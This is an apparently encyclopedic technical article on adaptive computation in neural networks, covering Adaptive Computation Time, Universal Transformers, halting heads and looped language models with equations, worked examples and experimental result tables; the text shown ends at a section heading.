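# Adaptive computation in transformers: Adaptive Computation Time, Universal Transformers, PonderNet and their successors

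## Fixed and variable computation in neural networks

Adaptive computation methods let a neural network use more computation on some inputs than on others. Most networks run the same sequence of calculations on every input, whether it is easy or hard. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) described a way for recurrent networks to learn how much computation to use on each input. The idea has returned in language models from 2025 and 2026 that run one group of layers several times before predicting a word.

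### How a transformer processes a token

A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Current language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

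The usual design is the transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feedforward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final hidden state into next-token probabilities.

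Attention uses three vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. The layer scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention can add information about the chicken to the vector for "it". The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. Each layer has its own entries in that cache, so a token that skips a layer leaves no key or value there for later tokens to use.

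Training uses real text to lower a number called the loss. For language models, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the average loss.

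Each layer applies the same parameters to every token. Different layers have different parameters, and during training each layer adapts to the output of the one below it. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), puts the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Every token that model processes goes through all 126 layers, whether it is a comma or the last digit of a long multiplication.

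This uniformity came with a design that made training faster. The older recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, using the same parameters at each element to update a state. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) points out that each update has to wait for the one before, which makes training slow. A transformer has no such dependence during training, so it can process all the tokens of a text at once. This is simplest when they all go through the same layers in the same order. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) describes the fixed stack of layers as trading per-token adaptability for architectural simplicity. Recurrent networks lacked this adaptability too. A longer input got more computation, but each element got the same amount, which the experimenter chose in advance.

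### Why a fixed amount of work is a problem

The length of a problem is a poor guide to how much work it takes to solve. Graves gives the example of Fermat's conjecture, which fitted in a margin but took three and a half centuries to prove. He also tested networks on a much smaller problem, parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones in a list is odd or even. Every input was a list of 64 numbers, but the number of entries the network had to take into account varied from 1 to 64. These entries were ones or minus ones, and the rest were zeros. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units got almost 40% of the lists wrong on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the network could apply that layer repeatedly before answering, the average error fell below 5%, provided the training penalty on extra steps was low enough. The more successful networks also took more steps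 on lists with more nonzero entries.

Computing the parity of 64 bits with a running tally takes 63 operations, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Combining the bits in pairs, then the 32 results in pairs, and so on down to a single answer also takes 63 operations, but they fit into six rounds. The longest chain of dependent operations is then 6 operations long instead of 63. The length of that chain is the depth of the computation, and the number of layers in a fixed stack limits it.

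A fixed stack of transformer layers can compute parity. Graves's baseline had one hidden layer and no attention, whereas attention can average all the bits at once, which amounts to counting them. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the minimum is two layers, and constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length under fairly realistic design constraints. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that transformers trained in practice still consistently struggle with parity on long inputs, even though suitable parameters exist. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) attributes this to parity's sensitivity, since flipping any single bit flips the answer. Parameters that compute such a function sit at a very sharp minimum of the loss, where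 a slight change ruins the result, and gradient descent rarely settles there.

For some other problems, the limit on depth itself is probably real. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that one pass through a transformer is a shallow circuit, meaning that its depth does not grow with the input. Given limited numerical precision, the pass falls into TC⁰, a class of constant-depth, moderate-size circuits with gates that can count. Enough processors working in parallel could solve the problems in this class in constant time. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) argues that transformers ended up in this class because their designers made them so parallel, and that any architecture built for training at massive scale will probably face similar restrictions.

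Two problems that seem to lie outside TC⁰ are state tracking (working out where each object is after a long series of swaps) and graph connectivity (deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another). *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) states that this exclusion rests on a widely held conjecture, and that nobody has proved unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

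The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas real inputs are finite. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates the input sizes that a given number of layers can handle. By its constructions, 32 layers are enough to track state over strings of 107 symbols and to determine connectivity in graphs of up to 128 vertices, while 80 layers are enough for about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion vertices. The growth is this fast because the required depth increases only with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing trick for parity, where doubling the number of bits adds one round. A model that repeats a block of layers can therefore handle inputs of any length by adding a few repetitions each time the length doubles. These results show what some setting of the parameters can compute, but in the paper's experiments, the depth needed for successful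 training on state tracking also followed the theory closely.

It is less settled how many practical tasks are like this. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all contain steps that depend on one another and that no amount of parallel hardware can efficiently shortcut. If that is right, some inputs need a great deal of depth and most need little. The everyday reason for adaptive computation is then mainly to avoid waste, since a fixed stack deep enough for the hard inputs also runs every easy token through all its layers.

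### Parameters, operations and time

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) found in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that the usual measures of efficiency can rank the same models in opposite orders. Three of these measures recur throughout the work on adaptive computation: the number of parameters, the number of arithmetic operations and wall-clock time.

Take a model with 4 layers that it runs 6 times, and compare it with a model of 24 distinct layers of the same shape. In a common layout, a layer whose hidden states have *d* numbers contains about 12*d*² parameters, and each token that passes through meets every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Ignoring the comparisons inside attention, which are equally numerous in both models, the counts are:

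- 4 layers run 6 times: 4 × 12*d*² = 48*d*² parameters, and 24 × 12*d*² = 288*d*² multiplications per token
- 24 distinct layers: 288*d*² parameters, and 288*d*² multiplications per token

The repeated model has a sixth of the 24-layer model's layer parameters but does the same amount of arithmetic. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained both models on 250 billion tokens of text, along with a model that runs its 4 layers only once. The 24-layer model had about a billion parameters. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

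| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run per token | Perplexity | Recall of facts (%) | Simple reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 4 | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 56.9 |
| 24 distinct layers | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 47.5 |

Repetition closed about half of the perplexity gap between the small model and the large one. The repeated model remained well behind on questions that a model must answer from memory, which is expected if a network stores facts in its parameters. On small synthetic reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments, it outperformed the large model, which has six times as many layer parameters. Those tasks are narrow, and the model with 24 distinct layers still did better on math word problems (29.3% against 24.8%). But the synthetic-task results are evidence against treating parameter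 count as a complete measure of a model's size.

For the same number of parameters, a model that repeats one layer needs more computation than a model with distinct layers, because its single layer must be much larger and runs many times. *Lessons on Parameter Sharing across Layers in Transformers* (2021) found that a Universal Transformer, the first transformer to repeat a layer in this way, took twice as long to train on English-to-German translation as a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. Repetition also saves little memory during training, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of every pass, just as it would for distinct layers.

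A model's running time is harder to predict than the amount of arithmetic it does, partly because some operations must wait for others. The operations inside a wide layer can run in parallel, but 24 layers have to run one after another whether or not they share parameters, so the repeated model above should take roughly as long per token as the 24-layer one. imec's *What is your GPU* explains that when a model generates text, the chip performs few operations on each number it fetches from memory, so the speed of fetching limits how fast the model runs. A method that removes many operations may therefore save little time if it leaves most of the fetching in place. "Speed" can also mean either throughput or the time each user waits. A system that processes 100 examples together in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second, but each user still waits the full second.

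Adaptive models are also measured by the average number of times a token goes through the repeated layers. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) describe this average, like the parameter count, as a misleading measure of the computing resources a model uses, partly because tokens processed together in a batch wait for the slowest one.

### Four ways to vary the work

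A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times for each token. Each run is called a step, and the maximum number of steps allowed is the cap. Reusing the same parameters at every step is called weight sharing. The number of steps can differ from token to token, as long as some mechanism determines when to stop.

A network can also stop before its last layer. The output layer can turn an intermediate hidden state into next-token probabilities, so an easy token can get its prediction from layer 10 of 24 and skip the rest. Researchers call this early exit, and it applies to looped models too. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) notes that the output layer can produce a prediction after any step.

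In token routing, a learned scoring layer chooses which tokens go through a given block, and the rest skip it. The best-known version, Mixture-of-Depths, fixes in advance how many tokens go through. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) distinguishes methods that fix this number from those that decide for each token individually.

Finally, a model can do more computation by writing more tokens, while the work per token stays the same. Each new token requires another full pass through the stack, with the text so far as input, so a chain of thought (reasoning written before the answer) adds effective depth, as *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes.

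Research on varying how much computation a network performs predates the transformer. Conditional computation, in which a learned policy switches parts of a network on and off, was already a research topic when Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-delimiting neural networks of 2012 had a neuron that ended the computation once its activation crossed a threshold. But no gradient passed through the halting time in those networks, so gradient descent could not tune when to stop along with the network's other parameters.

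## Adaptive Computation Time: learning when to stop

Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) to train a network to stop at the right moment. A network takes a whole number of steps, and a small change to a parameter usually leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether fewer steps would have been better. ACT therefore averages the results of all the steps, using weights that vary smoothly, and determines the stopping point from the same numbers as the weights. Graves built it for recurrent networks, and the Universal Transformer later applied it to each token of a text.

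### The algorithm

An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once for each element of its input. With ACT, it can update the state several times for each element. Every step uses the same parameters and receives the same element, along with a flag that is 1 on the first step and 0 afterwards. The flag lets the network distinguish a repeated calculation from a repeated element, such as the second "l" in "hello".

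After step *n*, the halting head (a small extra layer) reads the state *s*(*n*) and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

*h*(*n*) = σ(*w* · *s*(*n*) + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned parameters and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The network keeps a running total of these outputs and stops at the first step where the total reaches 1 − ε:

*N* = the smallest *n* for which *h*(1) + … + *h*(*n*) ≥ 1 − ε

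Graves set ε to 0.01. A sigmoid never reaches 1, so if the threshold were exactly 1, every element would need at least two steps.

The head outputs up to step *N* rarely add up to exactly 1, so they cannot serve as weights unchanged. ACT keeps the outputs of all the steps before the last and gives the last step whatever is left over, which is called the remainder:

*R* = 1 − (*h*(1) + … + *h*(*N* − 1))

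The weights are then *p*(*n*) = *h*(*n*) for the earlier steps and *p*(*N*) = *R* for the last. They sum to 1 and form the halting distribution. Both the state that the network carries to the next element and its output for the current one are weighted averages over the steps:

*s* = *p*(1)*s*(1) + … + *p*(*N*)*s*(*N*)

*y* = *p*(1)*y*(1) + … + *p*(*N*)*y*(*N*)

If steps were free, networks would tend to take as many as they could. Graves therefore added a ponder cost to the loss, equal to *N* + *R* for each element:

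total loss = prediction loss + τ × (the sum of *N* + *R* over all elements)

The weight τ sets the penalty for each step. A cap on *N*, set to 100 in most of the experiments, mainly guarded against very long runs early in training. Initializing *b* to 1 also helps prevent these, since the head's first outputs are then around 0.73 and the network stops after about two steps.

### A worked example

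In this made-up example, a network is working on a parity problem, and the head outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 at the first three steps. The network's own output is a score that is positive for "odd", negative for "even", and 0 when both are equally likely.

| Step | Head output | Running total | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
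| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so *N* = 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the ponder cost is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the averaged score is 1.0.

The average gives "odd" a probability of 73%, whereas the third step alone would have given it 98%. The average is lower because the third step, which has the most computation behind it, has the smallest weight. Averaging makes sense only if a blend of two states also blends what they represent. Graves thought this was reasonable because the internal vectors of neural networks often behave this way when added or subtracted. He also expected nearly all the weight to settle on one step as training went on, so the blending would no longer matter.

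### How the head learns

Because small changes in the head outputs do not change *N*, Graves treated it as a constant when computing gradients, so the ponder cost's gradient comes only from *R*. Raising the head output at any step before the last lowers *R* by the same amount, so minimizing the ponder cost pushes those outputs up. Once the outputs at steps 1 and 2 add up to at least 0.99, step 3 no longer runs.

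The prediction loss, *L*, affects the head as well. Raising *h*(*n*) moves weight from the last step to step *n*, so the gradient of the total loss for a step before the last is

∂*L*/∂*y* · (*y*(*n*) − *y*(*N*)) + ∂*L*/∂*s* · (*s*(*n*) − *s*(*N*)) − τ

Suppose the correct answer in the example is "odd". The loss is then 0.31, and it falls by about 0.27 for each unit the score rises, so ∂*L*/∂*y* is −0.27. A parity problem has only one element, so there is no next element to receive the state and the middle term is zero. For step 1 the gradient is −0.27 × (−1 − 4) − τ, or about 1.3 − τ. If τ is 0.01, the gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers *h*(1) and shifts weight to the third step, which had a better score. If all three scores were the same, the gradient would be −τ and *h*(1) would rise.

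The head output at the last step gets no gradient. Step 3 has a weight of 0.2 whether its head output is 0.4 or 0.9, so a small change in that output doesn't affect the loss. The head still learns, because it uses the same *w* and *b* at every step. But *PonderNet* (2021) describes ACT's gradient estimate for the computation cost as biased, and proposes a successor with unbiased estimates.

The ponder cost also jumps wherever *N* changes. Suppose training lowers the first two head outputs to 0.2 and 0.39 while the third stays at 0.4. The total is exactly 0.99, so the network still stops at step 3, at a cost of 3.41. If the second output falls slightly further, a fourth step runs, the remainder shrinks to about 0.01, and the cost jumps to about 4.01. An early version of Graves's paper wrongly described the cost as smooth, until several researchers pointed out the jumps. Training does not account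 for the jumps, and *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) found that they did no harm in image networks.

A seemingly more direct way to penalize computation is to minimize the expected number of steps under the halting distribution, which is smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. Graves tried a version of this in which each head output was the probability of stopping at that step if the network got that far. The trained networks ran many steps but were penalized for only a few, which he called cheating. The first head output was just below the threshold, the following ones were zero, and a much later one was high enough to stop.

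For example, if the halting outputs were 0.98 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 to 9 and 1 at step 10, the network would run ten steps, but the expected number of steps would be only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The tenth step would get 2% of the weight in the average, but the networks compensated by producing much larger states and outputs there than at step 1. The *N* + *R* cost of running ten steps is always at least 10.

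### The 2016 experiments

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and on Wikipedia text, training 20 networks at each of many values of τ. On the artificial tasks, τ ranged from 0.0001 to 1, and he counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

On parity, ACT brought the average error below 5% whenever τ was 0.03 or less, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of nonzero entries. Networks with the same low τ often took very different numbers of steps. Some of those with the lowest τ needed far more steps once a list had more than about 32 nonzero entries, which suggested to Graves that they had learned an inefficient procedure.

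The logic task also required the network to carry a result from one element to the next. Each element contained one to ten logic gates, such as AND or XOR, to apply in order, and the first gate took the previous element's result as one of its inputs. Without ACT, the error rate never fell much below 20%, but networks with ACT and τ at 0.01 or less made almost no errors. However, they did not always take fewer steps on easier inputs, and some took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate.

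For addition, the network read up to five numbers of up to five digits each and output the running sum. ACT networks solved this perfectly at every τ. The number of steps was roughly proportional to the number of digits, and the networks with the highest τ took close to one extra step for each extra digit, as in addition by hand.

These three tasks favour ACT by design, as Graves acknowledged. Each element requires a calculation with several stages, which puts a network that takes one step per element at a disadvantage. Sorting is a fairer test. The network read between 2 and 15 random numbers, one at a time, and then output their positions in sorted order. Networks trained with the best τ cut the error from about 12% to about 6%, but did roughly nine times as much computation. Most of the extra steps came near the end of the list, presumably because most of the comparisons take place then.

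On Wikipedia text, where the network had to predict the next character, ACT made little difference to accuracy and the networks took few extra steps. In the few text samples examined, the number of steps rose at the spaces between words, and rose further at commas and full stops. It did not rise on strings of digits such as ID numbers, even though the prediction loss there was high. More computation cannot help to predict a random digit, so a rule that took more steps wherever the loss was high would have wasted them.

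### Setting the price of a step

Graves called the method's sensitivity to τ a weakness. There is no obvious way to choose τ unless someone can express errors and computing time in the same units, such as money. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) found in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation* that the best τ changed when they changed another part of their network.

The problem has carried over to language models. Wu and colleagues trained looped language models with 140 million parameters and a cap of eight steps, using seven values of τ from 0.0001 to 1. With tokens stopping at a running total of 0.9, the results were:

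| τ | Average steps per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.003 | almost 8 |
| 0.01 | 7.2 |
| 0.03 | 6.8 |
| 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | 1 |

The number of steps varied much between tokens only at the two middle values. Lowering the threshold there made tokens stop earlier, but the benefit was small, because ACT models that averaged fewer than about 6.5 steps did worse than a looped model with no halting head that ran every token for the same number of steps. Stopping early therefore saved at most about one and a half steps out of eight.

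Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the same two extremes in *LT2*. Small changes to τ could switch a model from running every token for the maximum number of steps to stopping every token after one, they found, and the average number of steps could shift suddenly during training. Their preliminary runs reproduced problems that the developers of Ouro, a 2025 looped language model, had already reported. They add that when tokens in a batch stop at different steps, the software must either wait for the slowest token or use special code. For these reasons, they trained their models with a fixed number of steps.

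The two extremes probably occur because extra steps help most tokens in ordinary text only slightly. A single time penalty then tends to be either so low that almost no tokens stop early or so high that nearly all do. In addition tasks, by contrast, a network that stops too soon gets the answer wrong, and Graves's networks solved the task at every time penalty he tried.

### Adaptive, or merely repeated?

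ACT lets a network apply its layer more than once per element and vary the number of applications. Graves compared it with networks that took a single step, so his results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added the missing comparison. Their network repeats each element a fixed number of times, with the same first-step flag, and uses the last state instead of an average. They ran it on Graves's parity and addition tasks and called a task solved when accuracy reached 98%. The table gives the main results:

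| Task | Network | Solved | Training updates | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | One step | No | – | 1 |
| Parity | ACT, τ = 0.01 | Yes | 53,000 | 1.81 |
| Parity | ACT, τ = 0.005 | Yes | 356,000 | 2.03 |
| Parity | Fixed, 2 steps | Yes | 22,000 | 2 |
| Addition | ACT, τ = 0.01 | Yes | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| Addition | ACT, τ = 0.001 | No | – | 11.91 |
| Addition | Fixed, 2 steps | No | – | 2 |
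| Addition | Fixed, 3 steps | Yes | 997,000 | 3 |
| Addition | Fixed, 5 steps | Yes | 514,000 | 5 |

Plain repetition solved both tasks. It solved addition with three steps, compared with about five for the best ACT network, and with five steps it learned faster. On parity, ACT used slightly fewer steps. The training times look noisy (at τ = 0.001, ACT needed only 55,000 updates on parity), so small differences between them mean little.

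If two steps are enough for any list of 64 numbers, as the parity result indicates, the task in Graves's own experiment did not require more steps for lists with more nonzero entries. His networks used more steps on those lists because of the procedure they happened to learn.

With fixed repetition, the number of steps still has to be tuned, since two were too few for addition and very many made training unstable. Fojo and colleagues consider this number easier to interpret than τ. Their ACT networks also failed on addition at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, whereas Graves's succeeded at every value. They used a learning rate ten times higher than his and, unlike him, did not train in parallel, so their results may understate how well ACT can perform.

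Some evidence points the other way. Neumann and colleagues described ACT as a nearly differentiable "while" loop that can contain any computation, and they put attention inside it. Their network repeatedly reread a pair of sentences to judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. With ACT, it took five steps on average and was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0% for two, four and eight fixed steps.

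The adaptive network's one-point lead over the network with four fixed steps is weak evidence that adapting the number of steps helps. The researchers tuned the other settings for the adaptive network and reused them for the fixed ones, and they did not test five fixed steps. In a related comparison, they attributed ACT's advantage to its averaging over steps, which a network with a fixed number of steps could also do. In their own tests, a simpler network with under half as many parameters, which does not reread the sentences, reached 83.8%.

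### Images, and a probabilistic version

Varying computation makes more sense for images, since much of a photograph is often background. Figurnov and colleagues applied ACT to a residual network, an image classifier made of many small groups of layers, called units, that each add a correction to their input. Their network had 33 units in four blocks, and ACT determined how many units to run in each block.

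Unlike the steps of a recurrent network, these units do not share parameters, so the last units of a block got little training if the network seldom ran them. They then stayed poor, and running them was never worth the extra computation. To prevent this, the researchers started from a fully trained network and set the head's initial outputs to about 0.05, low enough that almost every unit ran at first. Weight sharing avoids the problem because every step trains the parameters that all the other steps use.

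Each adaptive network was compared with a fixed one that did about the same amount of arithmetic. Choosing one number of units for the whole image did not help. On the ImageNet photo-classification test, accuracy ranged from 0.1 points above the fixed network to 0.6 points below it.

In the spatial version, each position in the image has its own running total and stops separately. A stopped position keeps its current values, which its neighbours can still use. This version too only matched fixed networks at the resolution used in training, but it did better on larger images. One spatial network classified 78.4% of them correctly, the same as the full 33-unit network, with 28% less arithmetic. A fixed network that used about as much arithmetic as the spatial one got 77.6%. On a task that involved locating objects, another spatial network came within 0.2 points of the full network while using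 72% of the arithmetic in the part that processes the image. These figures count operations, and saving a similar share of time would need software that can skip individual positions efficiently.

*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) argued that ACT is an ad hoc approximation to a cleaner model in which the stopping step is random. In that model, the halting head's output at each step is the probability of stopping there, given that the network has reached that step. The training objective penalizes the expected number of steps. That penalty had led to cheating when outputs were averaged, but here the answer is the output of the chosen step alone, so a network gains nothing by inflating the output of a step it rarely chooses.

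Random choices have no gradient, so during training the researchers replaced each yes-or-no draw with a number that was usually close to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the resulting networks did about as well as spatial ACT for the same amount of computation. After training, they could also simply stop at the first step where the head outputs more than 0.5 and use only that step's result.

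Networks trained with spatial ACT lost at least 5% in accuracy under the same rule. Contrary to Graves's expectation, their halting weights had evidently not settled on one step, so the answer still depended on the weighted average across steps. Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that looped language models trained on averaged states also depend on the average.

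## Universal Transformers: one shared layer applied many times

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani et al., 2018) brought Adaptive Computation Time to the transformer. It replaces the stack of distinct layers with a single layer that runs repeatedly, and it can use a halting head to choose the number of steps for each token. The shared layer works without the halting head and vice versa, and many later versions kept the layer but dropped the head. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) suspects that this trend is partly due to a bad starting value for the head.

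### Revising all the tokens at once

The Universal Transformer repeatedly updates the hidden states of all tokens together, so its recurrence is over successive revisions of each token's vector rather than over positions in the sequence, as in a recurrent network. On a 50-token sentence, a Universal Transformer set to six steps makes six sequential updates, while a recurrent network makes 50.

Let *H*(*t*) be the table of hidden states after step *t*, with one row of *d* numbers per token. *H*(0) contains the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens at the start. One step is then

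*X*(*t*) = *H*(*t* − 1) + *P*(*t*)

*A*(*t*) = Norm(*X*(*t*) + Attention(*X*(*t*)))

*H*(*t*) = Norm(*A*(*t*) + Transition(*A*(*t*)))

The first line adds fixed numbers that mark the position and the step. Attention by itself ignores word order, so it needs a signal for position, and a shared layer has no other direct sign of how many times it has already run. For position *i* at step *t*, the numbers come in pairs:

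*P*(*i*, 2*j*) = sin(*i* / 10000^(2*j*/*d*)) + sin(*t* / 10000^(2*j*/*d*))

*P*(*i*, 2*j* + 1) = cos(*i* / 10000^(2*j*/*d*)) + cos(*t* / 10000^(2*j*/*d*))

In the second line, attention gathers information from the other positions. A residual connection adds *X*(*t*) back in, so attention only has to supply a correction. Norm is layer normalization, which rescales each row to a standard mean and spread. The third line applies the transition function, which is the usual feedforward network for some tasks and, for others, a convolution that also mixes neighbouring positions. Attention and the transition function use the same parameters at every step.

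A Universal Transformer with a fixed number of steps is an ordinary transformer whose layers all have the same parameters. The full model has an encoder and a decoder, each of which applies its own shared layer repeatedly. The encoder processes the input, and the decoder generates the output one token at a time, attending to the encoder's final states each time it applies its layer.

### Halting at each position

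Some words are more ambiguous than others, so Dehghani and colleagues let the number of steps differ between positions. As in the spatial version for images, each position has its own running total. Once the total passes the threshold, the position halts and the model copies its state unchanged to each later step, so other positions can still attend to it. The loop ends when every position has halted or the model reaches the cap, so the slowest token determines how long the whole sentence takes.

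The code printed in the paper differs from this description. It recomputes every position at every step and, when a position halts, freezes only the running blend of its states that becomes the output. Halting a position therefore saves no computation, and other positions attend to a state that is still changing.

The blend also differs from Graves's weighted average. At each step, the code multiplies the new state by that step's weight *w* and the old blend by 1 − *w*, starting from a blend of zeros. In the parity example above, the three steps had weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The code would instead give the three states final weights of 0.12, 0.4 and 0.2, leaving 0.28 on the initial zeros. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Universal Transformer* that these repeated factors of 1 − *w* can make the gradients vanishingly small.

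### The 2018 results

The paper tested the fixed-step and halting versions side by side on three sets of language tasks:

| Test | Standard transformer | Fixed steps | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, 10,000 examples: error (%) | 22.1 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| bAbI, 1,000 examples: error (%) | 26.8 | 8.50 | 7.78 |
| Agreement, no distracting nouns: accuracy (%) | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Agreement, five distracting nouns: accuracy (%) | 88.3 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
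| LAMBADA: perplexity | 7,321 | 319, 202 and 239 (6, 8 and 9 steps) | 142 |
| LAMBADA control passages: perplexity | 142 | 131, 129 and 129 (6, 8 and 9 steps) | 130 |

bAbI is a set of 20 kinds of question about short made-up stories, such as where the milk is after several people have carried it around. The table shows results for one model trained on all 20 kinds. Weight sharing accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the standard transformer, which overfitted whatever its size. Halting lowered the error by a further 0.18 points with the larger training set, but these figures come from the best of ten runs, which the researchers picked using validation data. The halting version's average over all ten runs was 1.12%, so a gap of 0.18 points could easily be chance.

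In these tests the model reads each sentence of the story as one vector, so each position is a sentence. Positions took 2.3 steps on average when the answer depended on one sentence, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. The three-sentence questions come with longer stories that contain more irrelevant material. In those stories, many positions halted after one or two steps while a few continued, apparently because the halting head had learned to halt early on irrelevant sentences.

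The agreement test measures whether the model ranks the correct verb form above the incorrect one after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "cabinet" is a distracting noun. Halting made almost no difference with up to two distracting nouns, but helped slightly more with each additional one.

In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the earlier sentences. The halting version averaged 8.2 steps, so the researchers also trained versions with a fixed 8 or 9 steps to check whether its advantage came only from more computation. The halting version still had the lowest perplexity, and the researchers suggest that halting acts as a regularizer, which discourages overfitting. The advantage looks much smaller in accuracy, with 19% of words correct compared with 17% to 18% for the fixed versions. Perplexity rises sharply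 when a model gives the right word a tiny probability, and halting probably avoided some of these cases. It brought no benefit on the control passages, which are ordinary text.

The paper gives no separate halting results for its algorithmic tasks. After training on strings of 40 digits, the Universal Transformer copied strings of 400 digits with 91% of the characters right, compared with 53% for a standard transformer, and got 35% of the strings entirely right. On addition, it got 34% of the characters and 2% of the whole answers right, compared with 7% and 0% for the standard transformer. The model had clearly not learned a procedure for addition that works at any length.

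On English-to-German translation, the fixed-step version scored 28.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A standard transformer with the same number of parameters scored 28.0. Adding halting to the Universal Transformer made its translations slightly worse than those of the fixed-step version.

### In what sense it is universal

The name refers to the theoretical claim by Dehghani and colleagues that, given enough memory, a Universal Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Their argument starts from the Neural GPU, an earlier network that applies the same convolution repeatedly. If the attention part of the Universal Transformer passes its input through unchanged, the transition function is a convolution, and the number of steps equals the input length, then the encoder is a Neural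 GPU, which they take to be universal.

This argument depends on two assumptions, enough memory and enough steps. The encoder's working memory is its table of hidden states, which has one row per input position. If each number in the table has a fixed precision, the table can hold only a limited amount of information, whereas a Turing machine can use as much tape as it needs. "Enough memory" therefore has to mean extra blank positions. The number of steps must also grow with the input, because a model that applies the layer six times to every input, or any number of times up to a constant cap, is a fixed-depth transformer with tied parameters.

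The argument does not rely on learned halting, as the paper notes. A rule such as "take as many steps as there are tokens" would be enough. Weight sharing makes such a rule possible because the model can run more steps without more parameters.

The contrast with standard transformers also depends on numerical precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that a standard transformer is Turing complete too, if its internal numbers can have unlimited digits. Real hardware has fixed precision, so the earlier distinction matters more in practice. Neither result implies that training will find the right parameters.

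A learned halting head does not necessarily provide the extra steps that larger problems need. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a Universal Transformer with halting to decide whether a path connects two points of a graph, using paths of one to five links. Attention could carry information across only one link per step, so longer paths needed more steps. The model still handled paths of six links, but did no better than guessing on paths of eight or more. The average number of steps at the two endpoints rose only from about 3 for the shortest paths to about 4.5 for the longest.

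Chen also ran a shared block without a halting head and set the number of steps externally. It averaged 71% accuracy on paths longer than those in training, compared with 62% for the halting version, although individual runs ranged from 62% to 76%. A version with a gate that helps each position keep its previous state solved paths of up to eight links and varied much less between runs.

### Too few parameters for the work

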